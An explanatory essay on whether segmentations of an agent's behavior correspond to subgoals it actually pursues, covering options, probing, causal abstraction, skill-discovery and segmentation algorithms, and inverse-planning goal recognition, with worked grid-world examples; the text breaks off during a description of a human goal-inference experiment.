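# Whether Behavioral Segmentations of an Agent Reflect the Subgoals It Pursues

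## What is a behavioral segment, and what could it correspond to inside an agent?

A behavioral segment is a stretch of an agent's recorded behavior that an observer treats as one unit. The agent may be a person, a mouse, a robot or a computer program. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from reward, researchers divide behavior into reusable skills. Neuroscientists divide the movements of mice into "syllables", short recurring patterns that typically last less than a second. Researchers in goal recognition, a branch of artificial intelligence, assign goals to sequences of actions. Segments often seem to reflect goals. Someone who sees a robot roll to a key, then to a locked door, then through the doorway will naturally say that it wanted the key first and the door second. A recording of the robot's movements may not be enough to show whether anything inside it corresponds to those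 goals.

The vocabulary for this question comes mostly from reinforcement learning. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step choice. At each time step, the agent perceives the *state* of its environment and picks an *action*, and the environment returns a number, the *reward*, along with the next state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's objective is a policy that maximizes the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The record of states and actions is a *trajectory*. A *segmentation* divides a trajectory into consecutive segments and usually labels each one.

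Their own contribution is the *option*, an action extended over time. It has three parts: the states in which it may start, a policy to follow, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. One of their examples is opening a door. The option is available only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step.

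An agent that chooses among options still produces one action after another, and Sutton and colleagues call the resulting rule for choosing each action its flat policy. This policy usually depends on history as well as the current state, because what the agent does in a given state depends on which option it is following. The trajectory an observer sees does not record the option, and an agent without options could follow the same flat policy if it kept track of the same history.

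A *subgoal* is an intermediate outcome that the agent represents and steers toward on the way to a further goal. An option can end without having one, because the 1999 framework allows options that time out wherever the agent is.

### Three agents, one trajectory

In a simple example, an agent starts in a corner of a walled grid of squares. It must pick up a key, carry it to a locked door, open the door and walk to an exit on the far side. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and no other reward. The shortest route takes twelve moves: four to the key, five more to the door and three more to the exit.

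Suppose three agents make exactly those twelve moves. The subgoal agent holds an entry in memory that amounts to "get the nearest key". It picks each move to get closer to the key, and once it has the key, it replaces the entry with one for reaching the door. The route planner has a map. Before moving, it compares whole routes from start to exit, discards those that fail at the locked door, and stores the shortest remaining route as a list of moves. That route includes the key because no route without it works, but the planner never sets "have the key" as a subgoal. The memorizer has no map or target and replays the twelve-move sequence it learned in training.

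A segmentation method whose only input is the trajectory has to treat these three alike. It gets the same input each time, so it cuts in the same places, at the key and at the door, and attaches the same three labels. As descriptions the labels are fine: every one of the agents does fetch the key. But every one of them also passes over the seventh square of the route, and nobody would call that a subgoal. Outcomes that an agent merely reaches on its way come cheap. For holding the key to be a subgoal, something inside the agent has to stand for that outcome, and the agent has to use it in choosing what to do. (Moving the key would expose the difference in this case, though behavioral tests of that kind have limits of their own.)

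### Three grades of correspondence

When someone claims that segments "match" an agent, the claim can have three quite different strengths.

*Predictive correspondence* means that the segments help to forecast behavior, whatever is inside the agent. A researcher can establish it from behavior alone by fitting the segmentation to some trajectories, forecasting new ones, and checking whether the forecasts beat those of a method without segments. All three agents pass this test in the unaltered grid, because anyone who knows that "go to the door" has just begun can predict the next five moves.

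*Decodable correspondence* means that someone can read the segments from the agent's internal activity. Showing this requires recordings of neurons or of an artificial network's activations, plus controls to rule out an accidental reading.

*Causal correspondence* means that changing the internal variable that matches a segment changes the behavior as the segmentation predicts. Recordings alone can't establish this, so it requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the agent's internal activity or surroundings made to see what the behavior depends on.

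### What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers usually test for the decodable grade with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a variable from internal activity. In the grid, a researcher would record each agent's activity at every step, label each step with its segment, train the probe on some runs, and test it on others.

Even if a probe is right nearly every time, the agent may not have subgoals. The memorizer has none, but it must somehow keep its place in the list, and steps one to four are exactly the segment "fetch the key". A probe can therefore learn to turn the step count into a segment label and identify the segments perfectly.

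Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the representation it reads. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to recover the word's part of speech from those numbers. They also built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary got one of 45 tags at random and kept it wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing which word had which tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes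 were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could also learn most of the random tags, so its success is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by a tenth of a point.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to the control task. In that task, it argues, a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb, which makes the task unlike language and rather trivial, since it can be solved by memorization alone. That is a fair complaint about this particular baseline, but raw accuracy still needs a baseline to be compared against.

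Even a selective probe does not show that a network uses the information the probe recovers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One internal unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds the whole sum. The output weights on the first two units are zero, so a probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit even though that unit has no effect on the answer.

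Trained networks behave this way too. The nearest case to the grid is in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied a type of network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes recovered many task variables from the network's activity, but deleting the directions the probes found hurt performance about as little as deleting random ones. In a language model, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe into its component features. Removing features that both the probe and the model's behavior depended on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

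A variable can also affect a network's output without being easy to decode. In vision networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activity that changed the predicted count when researchers swapped it between images, although probes could recover little about the count from it. The grades are therefore not strictly ordered, and a failed probe doesn't prove that a variable has no effect.

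Failed interventions also need careful interpretation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to push a language model's internal state toward a different answer, at a point where the push should have worked if the method worked at all. The answer changed in none of 400 cases. Because the method failed this check, the paper draws no conclusion about the model from the result. The maze result is stronger in this respect, because interventions on the network's full state changed its behavior noticeably more than the deletions did.

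### Making the causal grade precise

"Changes the behavior as the segmentation predicts" is still loose. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, supply an exact version. They begin with two causal models of the same system. The low-level one is the network, with its neurons and weights. The high-level one is a short algorithm with a few meaningful variables. An alignment assigns a separate group of neurons to each high-level variable and says which neuron values count as which value of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a high-level counterpart ω(i),

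τ(outcome of the network under i) = outcome of the algorithm under ω(i),

where τ translates neuron values into values of the algorithm's variables. In words: change the neurons, let the network run and translate the result, or translate the change first and run the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same place.

Their worked example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, whether the second does, and whether those two results agree. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches, the second doesn't, and the answer is "false". The researchers then run the network on a second input whose first pair doesn't match, copy the activity of the neurons aligned with "first pair matches", and paste it into the original run. If the network works like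 the algorithm, it should now behave as though neither pair matched and switch to "true". This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. A network that the researchers had wired by hand to follow the algorithm agreed with it on all of the more than half a million possible swaps.

The same swap applies to the grid. The high-level model has one variable, "current target", which can be key, door or exit, and each move takes the agent closer to the target. Suppose we copy the activity that holds the target just after the agent has picked up the key, and paste it in while the agent is still at the start. The model predicts that the agent will head for the door without the key, and the subgoal agent does. In the memorizer, the closest match for the variable is the step count. Pasting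 that in makes the memorizer play moves five to nine from the wrong square, and it may hit a wall. The route planner fails in the same way, because it also works through a list of moves once it has set off.

A causal claim about a subgoal is only as good as the restrictions on the map used to translate between the network and the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can count as implementing any algorithm. The paper also reports 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a standard language task with randomly initialized language models, which had learned nothing. Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, but there is good evidence that networks encode some things non-linearly, so this restriction is an assumption that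 could be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) grants that lax maps let in too many claims about representation, and suggests judging such claims by how they bear on generalization and prediction. A report of high accuracy that omits the restrictions on the map is therefore hard to interpret.

### Pattern or mechanism?

All this assumes that a subgoal is something inside the agent, which not everyone accepts. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that a pattern is real if it can be used to compress the data. Suppose 900 dots in ten rows alternate ten black and ten white, with some random errors. If giving the rule and its exceptions is shorter than listing every dot, the pattern is there in the data, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Dennett holds that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do.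 They let an observer predict that someone will duck when a brick comes flying, which nobody could work out neuron by neuron. Jerry Fodor also required matching structures in the brain. Dennett considers this unnecessary, because rules of thought need no more be written down inside a thinker than the principles of aerodynamics need be written in a bird's wing. Dennett also accepts the awkward consequence that two observers might find different patterns in one person and both predict well, yet disagree about crucial cases with no deeper fact to decide between them.

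On Dennett's view, an agent has the subgoal of getting the key if the short description "it gets the key, then opens the door" predicts its behavior well, and there is nothing further to find out about whether it has that subgoal. But Dennett need not attribute a subgoal to the memorizer, because twelve moves on one grid are hardly a pattern and the description would fail as soon as the grid changed.

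The harder case is an agent whose behavior fits the description everywhere. Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, ten years before Dennett's paper. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with what the questioner has typed so far, and prints the next line. It can answer anything sensibly, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the cleverness was the programmers'. Two systems could thus share every actual and possible response while only one of them thinks, because they produce the responses differently. The argument rules out only some kinds of processing, and Block allows that Martians who process information quite differently from humans could be perfectly intelligent. At least one published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*,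 calls the argument unsound and holds that the machine's linguistic behavior matters, not its inner processing.

Block's argument was about intelligence, but it also applies to subgoals, and the machine could be built for a small grid. On a ten-by-ten grid without inner walls, there are about 94 million ways to place an agent, a key, a door and an exit on separate squares, and about another million once the agent is carrying the key. A table with the right next move for each would fit on an ordinary laptop. It would produce the same moves as the subgoal agent on every such grid, wherever the key was. For Dennett, an agent that used the table would have the subgoal because its behavior shows the pattern. Someone who follows Block would want to examine how the agent chooses its moves before deciding whether it has the subgoal.

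## How do algorithms find skills and subgoals?

Algorithms that divide behavior into skills differ in where they get those skills. Some compute them from a map of the environment, some build them into an agent while it learns, and some fit them to recordings of an agent whose workings may be unknown. The methods share much of their mathematics, so it is better to sort them by the source of the skills, which also determines what the skills can be evidence of.

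### Subgoals computed from a map

A standard test for these methods is the four-rooms grid, which Sutton and colleagues used in their 1999 paper on options. Suppose each room measures five squares by five, and a doorway one square wide, in the middle of the wall, joins it to each of its two neighbors. That makes 104 squares. Most people who look at this map would say that the doorways are the natural subgoals. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, turned that intuition into a formula. They score each state v by

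Σ (σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ) · wₛₜ

where the sum runs over all pairs of other states s and t. Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those routes that pass through v, and wₛₜ is a weight for how much the trip matters. With equal weights the score is *betweenness*, a common measure of how central a point is in a network. A state counts as a subgoal if it scores higher than its immediate neighbors.

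To see what this gives in the four rooms, take one doorway and count the trips that need it. Leaving out the doorway itself, there are 5,253 pairs of squares. Every trip between the two rooms on either side of it has to go through, which accounts for 625 pairs. Trips between diagonally opposite rooms can go either way round, and by symmetry the doorway carries half of them, worth another 625 pairs. Trips that start or end in one of the other doorways add about 50. So roughly a quarter of all shortest routes run through this one square, while a square in an outer corner of the grid carries the equivalent of fewer than three pairs. (Strictly, the peaks are the squares just inside each doorway, because they carry nearly all the doorway's traffic plus some of their own room's. Şimşek and Barto found the same in a grid with two rooms.)

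All of this follows from the walls. Nobody has put an agent in the grid yet, let alone one with subgoals.

The weights can reflect the task. For tic-tac-toe, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to routes that end in a win and 0 to all others, and the top-scoring state was one from which the player could set up a fork, a double threat that the opponent can't block. In several small domains, agents given skills for reaching the subgoals this method found learned new tasks faster than agents that had only single moves, and faster than agents with the same number of randomly chosen subgoals. This is a good reason to give an agent such skills, but it isn't evidence that an agent that wasn't given them has developed them itself.

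An earlier method, from McGovern and Barto's *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density* (2001), does use an agent's experience. It looks for states that are common on successful trajectories and absent from unsuccessful ones, so the agent must have completed the task at least once, and usually many times. Şimşek and Barto point out that this method never finds a doorway that isn't on the way to the goal. The doorways it does find still depend on where the walls are, and the agent's trajectories mostly serve to reveal that layout.

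Machado, Bellemare and Bowling's *eigenoptions*, from 2017, use the same kind of map but a different calculation. It starts with the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each square's number of neighbors on the diagonal and −1 for every pair of adjacent squares. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every square, and those with small eigenvalues change slowly from one square to the next. For two rooms joined by a doorway, the slowest-changing eigenvector, apart from the constant one, is negative throughout one room, positive throughout the other, and crosses zero at the doorway. An eigenoption rewards each move by the change in the number assigned to the agent's square, and ends where no move can raise that number further. This happens at the far end of the second room, so the agent walks through the doorway without stopping. The two methods therefore find different subgoals in the same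 map, and neither set is wrong.

Herbert Simon had an image for the general lesson. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon describes an ant making its way home across a beach. Its path twists and doubles back and is hard to describe, but the complexity is in the beach, since the ant is only getting round whatever lies in front of it. Doorways do for an agent in the four rooms what ripples in the sand do for the ant. Even an agent that wandered at random would pass through them whenever it changed rooms. Cuts at the doorways are therefore what one should expect from nearly any agent, whether or not it aims for them. (People may well plan by way of bottlenecks, but that takes evidence about people.)

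### Units built into the agent

If a designer builds the units into the agent, there is no doubt that it has them. Option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017, gives the agent a fixed number of options and a rule for choosing among them. Training adjusts this rule and every part of the options to increase reward. To learn when an option should stop, the algorithm estimates Q(s, o), the expected reward from continuing the current option o in state s, and V(s), the expected reward from choosing again in that state. Where Q(s, o) is lower than V(s), training makes the option more likely to stop.

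A researcher can see which option is active inside such an agent, and can switch it and observe how the behavior changes. By the standards of the previous section, this is about the strongest correspondence possible. But nothing in the training gives an option a subgoal, and often the options don't even divide the behavior into segments of a useful length.

Reward alone gives no reason to divide up a task. In a Markov decision process, an ordinary step-by-step policy can already earn the maximum reward, so one option can learn the entire task and never stop, leaving the others unused. Options can also shrink to a single step, which makes them no different from actions. The stopping rule encourages this. If the agent takes the best available option whenever it chooses again, V(s) equals the highest Q, so the current option's value can at most equal V(s). Whenever it is slightly lower, perhaps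 because of a small estimation error, training makes the option more likely to stop.

A common remedy is to penalize the agent for switching options. If the current option is worth 9.9 and the best alternative is worth 10, the agent should switch, but with a penalty of 0.2 it should continue with the current option. Options then last longer, but how much longer depends on the size of the penalty, which the designer chooses.

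Reward-based methods also do badly where reward is rare. Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), which Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019, drops the task's reward altogether. At the start of each episode the agent receives a random skill number z and keeps it until the end. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states the agent visits and guesses the number. The agent's reward in state s is

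log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true number and p is the probability of drawing that number in the first place. With ten equally likely skills, a state that lets the discriminator be 90% sure earns ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A state that leaves it guessing at random earns nothing.

This method rewards skills for being easy to tell apart. In the grid with the key and the door, ten skills might settle in ten different parts of the floor, and one might consist of pacing along the north wall. The number z is inside the agent and controls what it does, but it is only a label, so someone has to watch skill 4 to learn what it does. Because z never changes during an episode, it marks no boundaries within one.

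A more recent design comes much closer to the definition of a subgoal. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) object in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* that most skill-discovery algorithms try to recreate an entire state. A robot that once picked up a cup from a cluttered table would succeed at repeating that skill only if it also returned everything else on the table to where it was the first time. Their agent instead tries to identify the few features that mattered.

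It first estimates the novelty of states, which falls roughly as 1/√N after N visits to similar states. When novelty on a stretch of exploration rises more than one standard deviation above its running average, the algorithm compares the most novel state with less novel ones from around the same time. In the simpler version, it resets one feature at a time to its value in a less novel state and estimates the novelty again. If putting a key back where it was removes most of the novelty, the algorithm treats the key's position as relevant, and it ignores features such as wall color if resetting them makes no difference. It then builds a classifier that checks only the relevant features. The classifier determines when the new option ends and supplies the reward for learning it. The network that picks the agent's moves also receives the selected features as input.

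So this agent does represent an outcome and steer toward it. It reached the best final scores in all three test games, including the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has long been hard for algorithms because its rewards are so far apart. A version that matched every pixel of the screen did worse in all three games, and in two of them it did worse than an agent that had no options and only sought novelty.

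The subgoals are strange, though. Some only require the player to be in a certain part of the screen, in any room. Others depend on moving enemies, which the agent can't control. One was to pick up a key with exactly one life left. An observer who watched the agent fetch that key would write down "get the key" and be wrong about the subgoal, even though the agent did have one.

### Cutting up recordings

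Most questions about segments and subgoals concern an agent that the observer did not build. The observer then has only recordings, so the algorithm must find the units of behavior in them.

Changepoint detection is the plainest approach. It treats the trajectory as a signal and looks for places where the signal's statistics shift, by choosing the cuts that minimize

(misfit within each segment, summed over segments) + β × (number of cuts).

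Without the second term, the best segmentation would cut at every step, since a one-step segment fits itself perfectly. A larger β gives fewer, longer segments. Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, applied a changepoint algorithm called PELT to demonstrations of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. They first trained a network to match each step to one of a few codes, using labels for each demonstration's task. Steps from a skill that only one task uses lay close to a single code, while steps from shared skills lay between several, so the uncertainty about the code jumped where a demonstration switched between the two kinds of skill. PELT detected these jumps rather than changes in the raw movements. Later stages added finer cuts, merged neighboring segments that looked alike, and then forced every demonstration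 of a task into the same sequence of skills.

Another way to find boundaries between skills is to train a network to predict the agent's next action and mark the places where it gave the actual action a low probability. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) lists three conditions for this to work. The agent must stick with a skill for a while, its actions within a skill must be predictable, and when it switches it must do something that would have been unlikely under the old skill. These conditions are reasonable, but an agent need not meet them. If the key lay on the straight line from the start to the door, an agent could pick up the key and continue to the door without making a move the network found unlikely.

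#### Options as hidden variables

A fuller approach writes down how an agent with options would produce a trajectory, and then finds the options that make the recorded trajectory most probable. Giammarino and Paschalidis (2021), in *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, give the likelihood. At each step t the agent is in state sₜ with an option oₜ₋₁ left over from the step before. It decides whether to stop that option (bₜ = 1) or keep it (bₜ = 0), chooses a new one if it has stopped, and then takes an action aₜ. The recording shows only the states and actions, so the formula adds up every possible history of options and stops:

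P(states, actions) = Σ over all o, b of ∏ₜ π_stop(bₜ | sₜ, oₜ₋₁) · π_choose(oₜ | oₜ₋₁, sₜ, bₜ) · π_act(aₜ | sₜ, oₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The last factor is the environment's response, which doesn't depend on the options. Together, the factors form a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen variable changes over time and affects what the observer sees.

Maximizing the sum directly is hard, so the usual method, expectation-maximization, alternates between two easier steps. It first uses its current guess at the policies to calculate how probable each option is at each moment. Suppose option 1 moves right with probability 0.9 and option 2 with probability 0.2, and the two were equally likely beforehand. If the agent moves right, the probability of option 1 rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. The agent's earlier and later actions also change this probability. The algorithm then refits the three policies,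 counting each time step toward each option in proportion to these probabilities. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving, though the result may be only a local optimum, meaning a solution that is better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall.

The formula assumes that the demonstrator has options, as do the guarantees that such a fit will converge on the right ones. The formula will return options even for an agent that has none.

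In *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues (2020) segmented 5,000 trajectories between random starts and goals in the four rooms. Their hidden Markov model is "sticky", meaning that it favors staying with the same skill from one step to the next, and it infers the number of skills from the data. For each skill, it also uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that would explain the moves. The model found four skills. After the researchers discarded rare endpoints, all four skills ended in or right next to a hallway. The researchers describe the resulting options as very similar to the ones Sutton and colleagues made by hand.

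The abstract refers to human demonstrations, but the trajectories came from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of single actions and has no options. The method therefore recovered hallway options from a demonstrator that didn't have any. A new agent still learned much faster with these options than without them. But they reflect the structure of the environment rather than options the demonstrator was using, much as the ant's path in Simon's example reflects the shape of the beach.

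#### Likelihood and its collapse

Likelihood has the same weakness as reward. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single skill covering a whole trajectory can reproduce the recording perfectly, and so can a string of skills that each last one step. Likelihood alone doesn't distinguish these extremes from a more sensible segmentation in between, so an algorithm needs another criterion to choose one.

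*CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to read a trajectory, predict where the first segment ends, and summarize that segment in a code. The network then masks the part it has covered and moves on to the next segment. A second network reproduces the actions in each segment from the states and the code. The objective rewards accurate reproduction and penalizes boundaries and codes that stray from a prior. The prior on a segment's length ℓ is a Poisson distribution, proportional to λ^ℓ/ℓ!. It favors lengths near λ, which discourages segments that are a single step or the whole trajectory. The researchers choose λ and also tell the network the number of segments.

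The method of Jiang and colleagues, called LOVE, asks for brevity. Among the solutions that reproduce the data well enough, it looks for the one that minimizes

(average number of segments per trajectory) × (entropy of the skill labels).

Entropy is the average amount of information needed to say which skill comes next, so the product is the length of the message that would tell someone the sequence of skills. This is an application of *minimum description length*, the principle that the best account of some data is the one that lets you write the data down most briefly. (Dennett's test for a real pattern is a close relative.)

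One of their own test sets is simple enough to work through by hand. Each sequence has 18 colored frames, made by joining six patterns of three frames each. A pattern is all yellow with probability 0.4, all blue with probability 0.4, or all green with probability 0.2. Naming a pattern takes 1.055 nats on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so naming six takes about 6.3. Suppose we write down 100 such sequences, along with a dictionary that spells out every unit we might use. Each frame in the dictionary takes ln 3, or about 1.1, nats. The last column adds a penalty of 1 nat for every unit used, much like the β in changepoint detection.

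| Unit | Units per sequence | Message | Dictionary | Total | Total with fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 18 | 1,899 | 3 | 1,902 | 3,702 |
| One pattern (3 frames) | 6 | 633 | 10 | **643** | 1,243 |
| Two patterns (6 frames) | 3 | 633 | 59 | 692 | **992** |
| Whole sequence | 1 | 633 | 14,416 | 15,049 | 15,149 |

Minimizing description length divides the data into the three-frame patterns that generated it. If the observer adds a penalty for each cut, the best cuts fall after every second pattern, even though the frames and the process that generated them are the same.

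In the message column, the message is 633 nats long for any unit at least one pattern long, so only the dictionary's length rules out the whole-sequence unit. LOVE leaves the dictionary out, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They rely instead on a limited number of skills and on the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple solutions. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024), which adapts the same objective, also caps the number of skills in place of a dictionary term. This can work well in practice. On the colored frames, LOVE came very close to the shortest possible message and scored 0.91 for its boundaries, against 0.82 for a method that only maximized likelihood. The two fitted the data about equally well, so the better boundaries came from LOVE's penalty on message length.

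### How often the cuts match the labels

Those scores are F1 scores, the usual measure for boundaries. F1 combines precision (the share of proposed cuts that are correct) with recall (the share of true cuts that the method finds). A perfect score is 1.

Jiang and colleagues also tested LOVE on 2,000 demonstrations in a ten-by-ten grid where an agent picks up three objects in order. LOVE scored 0.92 at finding the moments when the agent finished with one object and started on the next. Two methods that maximized likelihood scored 0.32, with near-perfect recall but a precision of 0.19, because they had collapsed into one-step skills and marked a boundary at every step. Forcing skills to last at least three steps raised their scores only to 0.35 and 0.36.

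A segmentation can put boundaries in the wrong places and still produce useful skills. One of those two methods, with the minimum length, produced skills that moved the agent toward objects but stopped at seemingly random places. On new three-object tasks, these skills helped an agent learn about as fast as LOVE's did, though LOVE's helped more on five-object tasks. Faster learning is therefore weak evidence that a segmentation has found the true boundaries.

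CompILE reliably found the boundaries in a similar grid when the task was to pick things up. In a harder test, a simulated arm had to touch colored targets in order. CompILE recovered 62.0% of boundaries exactly with three targets and 41.7% with five, even though Kipf and colleagues had given it the number of segments. Cutting at surprising actions recovered 24.8% and 21.6%. When the researchers supplied the right code for each segment during training, CompILE recovered 99.5% and 98.4%.

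In the grid world, the demonstrator was a route-finding program working from a list of object types, such as "visit tree", so its subgoals were known. CompILE's codes mostly tracked where in the grid the agent was going, with little regard to the type of object there. The cuts can therefore be right while the labels describe a different goal from the demonstrator's. "Go to that square" and "go to the tree" describe any single trajectory equally well, and nothing in the training objective favors the tree.

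Results from 2026 depend heavily on the material being segmented. In short robot demonstrations, they can look nearly perfect if the scoring tolerates small timing errors. *Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.67 over four tasks when a cut has to fall within 0.2 seconds of the labeled one. The same cuts score 0.92 at 0.5 seconds and 0.98 at 0.8 seconds. There were only 20 trajectories, but the size of the increase is a reason not to compare scores from papers that allow different tolerances.

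In the kitchen, Zhu and colleagues trained a stopping rule on the segments they found, and it was 93.7% accurate to within four steps of the labeled boundaries. They also tested how well a policy with skills predicted the demonstrator's next move. Its average squared error was about 7, compared with 2.1 for a policy that knew the task and had no skills. The spread around both figures is wide. Still, predictive correspondence requires a method with segments to predict better than one without them, and this one didn't, even though its segments matched the human labels well.

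Long, messy recordings are much harder to segment. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) compared CompILE and an older method called OMPN with their own method, HiSD, in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*. HiSD groups frames that look alike and penalizes rapid changes of label. They measured the overlap between found and labeled segments, with 100% being a perfect match. On the easiest task, collecting wood and stone in the two-dimensional game Craftax, CompILE scored highest at 76%, and HiSD scored 63%. When the agent had to make a stone pickaxe, with the steps in varying order, HiSD scored 59% and CompILE 32%. In full Minecraft, CompILE fell to 6%, while HiSD scored 31% with 44 kinds of skill and 38% with 14 broader ones.

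CompILE was given more information in this comparison, including the order of the subtasks and the number of segments. But Minecraft suited it badly, because the researchers had to convert all the keyboard and mouse input into 2,385 separate actions to run it. HiSD's lead is probably real, but even the best of the three methods agreed with little more than a third of the labels' extent.

Subgoals are hard to identify partly because different ones can look the same for a while. From the player's viewpoint, walking toward a tree looks the same as walking toward a rock. HiSD labels such stretches using what surrounds them, so a walk can get its label from what the player does on arrival. That is sensible for sorting video, but if the player set out for the rock and changed course halfway, the label would be wrong for the first half of the walk.

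The Minecraft labels have a similar limitation. Harvey and colleagues generated them from changes in the player's inventory and a log of interactions with blocks, and they caution that this "ground truth" is not a universal truth. The player was VPT, an OpenAI neural network that learned the game largely from videos of people playing it. A perfect score would have shown that the segments matched the game's record of events. It would not have shown whether VPT was pursuing "get wood" as a subgoal when it collected wood, because the comparison didn't examine VPT's internal activity.

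## How does an observer infer goals from actions?

The Minecraft labels recorded what the player did, while in goal recognition an observer tries to infer why an agent is doing something. The observer starts with some possible goals, works out how a sensible agent would pursue each one, and favors the goals that best fit the recorded actions. Unlike many segmentation methods, this approach assumes that the agent has goals and is reasonably good at pursuing them.

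### Planning in reverse

A planner is a program that takes a goal and finds a cheap sequence of actions that achieves it. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to use an ordinary planner in the other direction, to get from actions to goals. The observer supplies a model of the environment, a list of possible goals, and a prior probability for each. For every goal G, the planner then runs twice. It finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the cheapest plan that achieves the goal without following them. The difference in cost is

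Δ = cost(G, with O) − cost(G, without O).

A negative Δ means that the observed actions save the agent effort if G is its goal. A positive Δ means that they are a detour. The likelihood of the actions under the goal is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. Bayes' rule then multiplies each likelihood by the goal's prior and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

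Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on an open floor, and each move counts as 1. A charger is due north and a printer is due south. The robot takes one step north. If its goal is the charger, the step is on the direct route, and avoiding it would take two extra moves, one to the side and one back, so Δ is −2. If its goal is the printer, the step adds two moves, so Δ is +2. With β = 1, the likelihood of the step is 0.88 if the goal is the charger and 0.12 if it is the printer. Since the priors are equal, the probability that the robot is going to the charger is also 0.88.

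A second step north raises the probability that the robot is heading for the charger to 0.98. This probability also depends on the observer's assumptions. After the first step, a β of 0.5 gives 0.73 instead of 0.88, because a less efficient robot is more likely to step the wrong way. If the observer instead keeps the original β but assumes that the robot goes to the printer nine times out of ten, the probability after the first step is only 0.45.

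Allowing for inefficiency was the main advance over the researchers' previous method, which kept only goals for which the observed actions fit an optimal plan. In one example, an agent wanders across a grid toward one of six goals, A to F. Its path doesn't follow a shortest route to any of them, so the older method would have ruled out all six. The newer method favored A, B and C for the first three steps, C and D after step 7, and only E, the correct goal, after step 11.

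Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, including stacking lettered blocks into words and breaking into computer servers. The blocks problems had 20 possible words. Given a tenth of the actions, the method always ranked the correct word at the top, but on average six words tied for that rank. Given half the actions, about two did. In all six kinds of problem, the correct goal was always among the top-ranked ones when the method had at least half of the actions and used a planner that finds optimal plans. These results are good, but the agents suited the method, because each sequence of actions came from a plan for a goal on the list, within the same model of the environment that the method used.

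The method reveals little about whether having the key is a goal of the agent in the walled grid from the first section. No plan reaches the exit without the key, so an agent whose goal is to reach the exit is already certain to fetch it. If the observer adds "have the key" to the list of possible goals, fetching the key is equally likely under both goals, so seeing the agent fetch it leaves the observer's priors unchanged.

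### The goals people see

People also infer goals from movement. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether they do this by something like reverse planning. Sixteen people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. The maze had three marked goals and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it. The researchers told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

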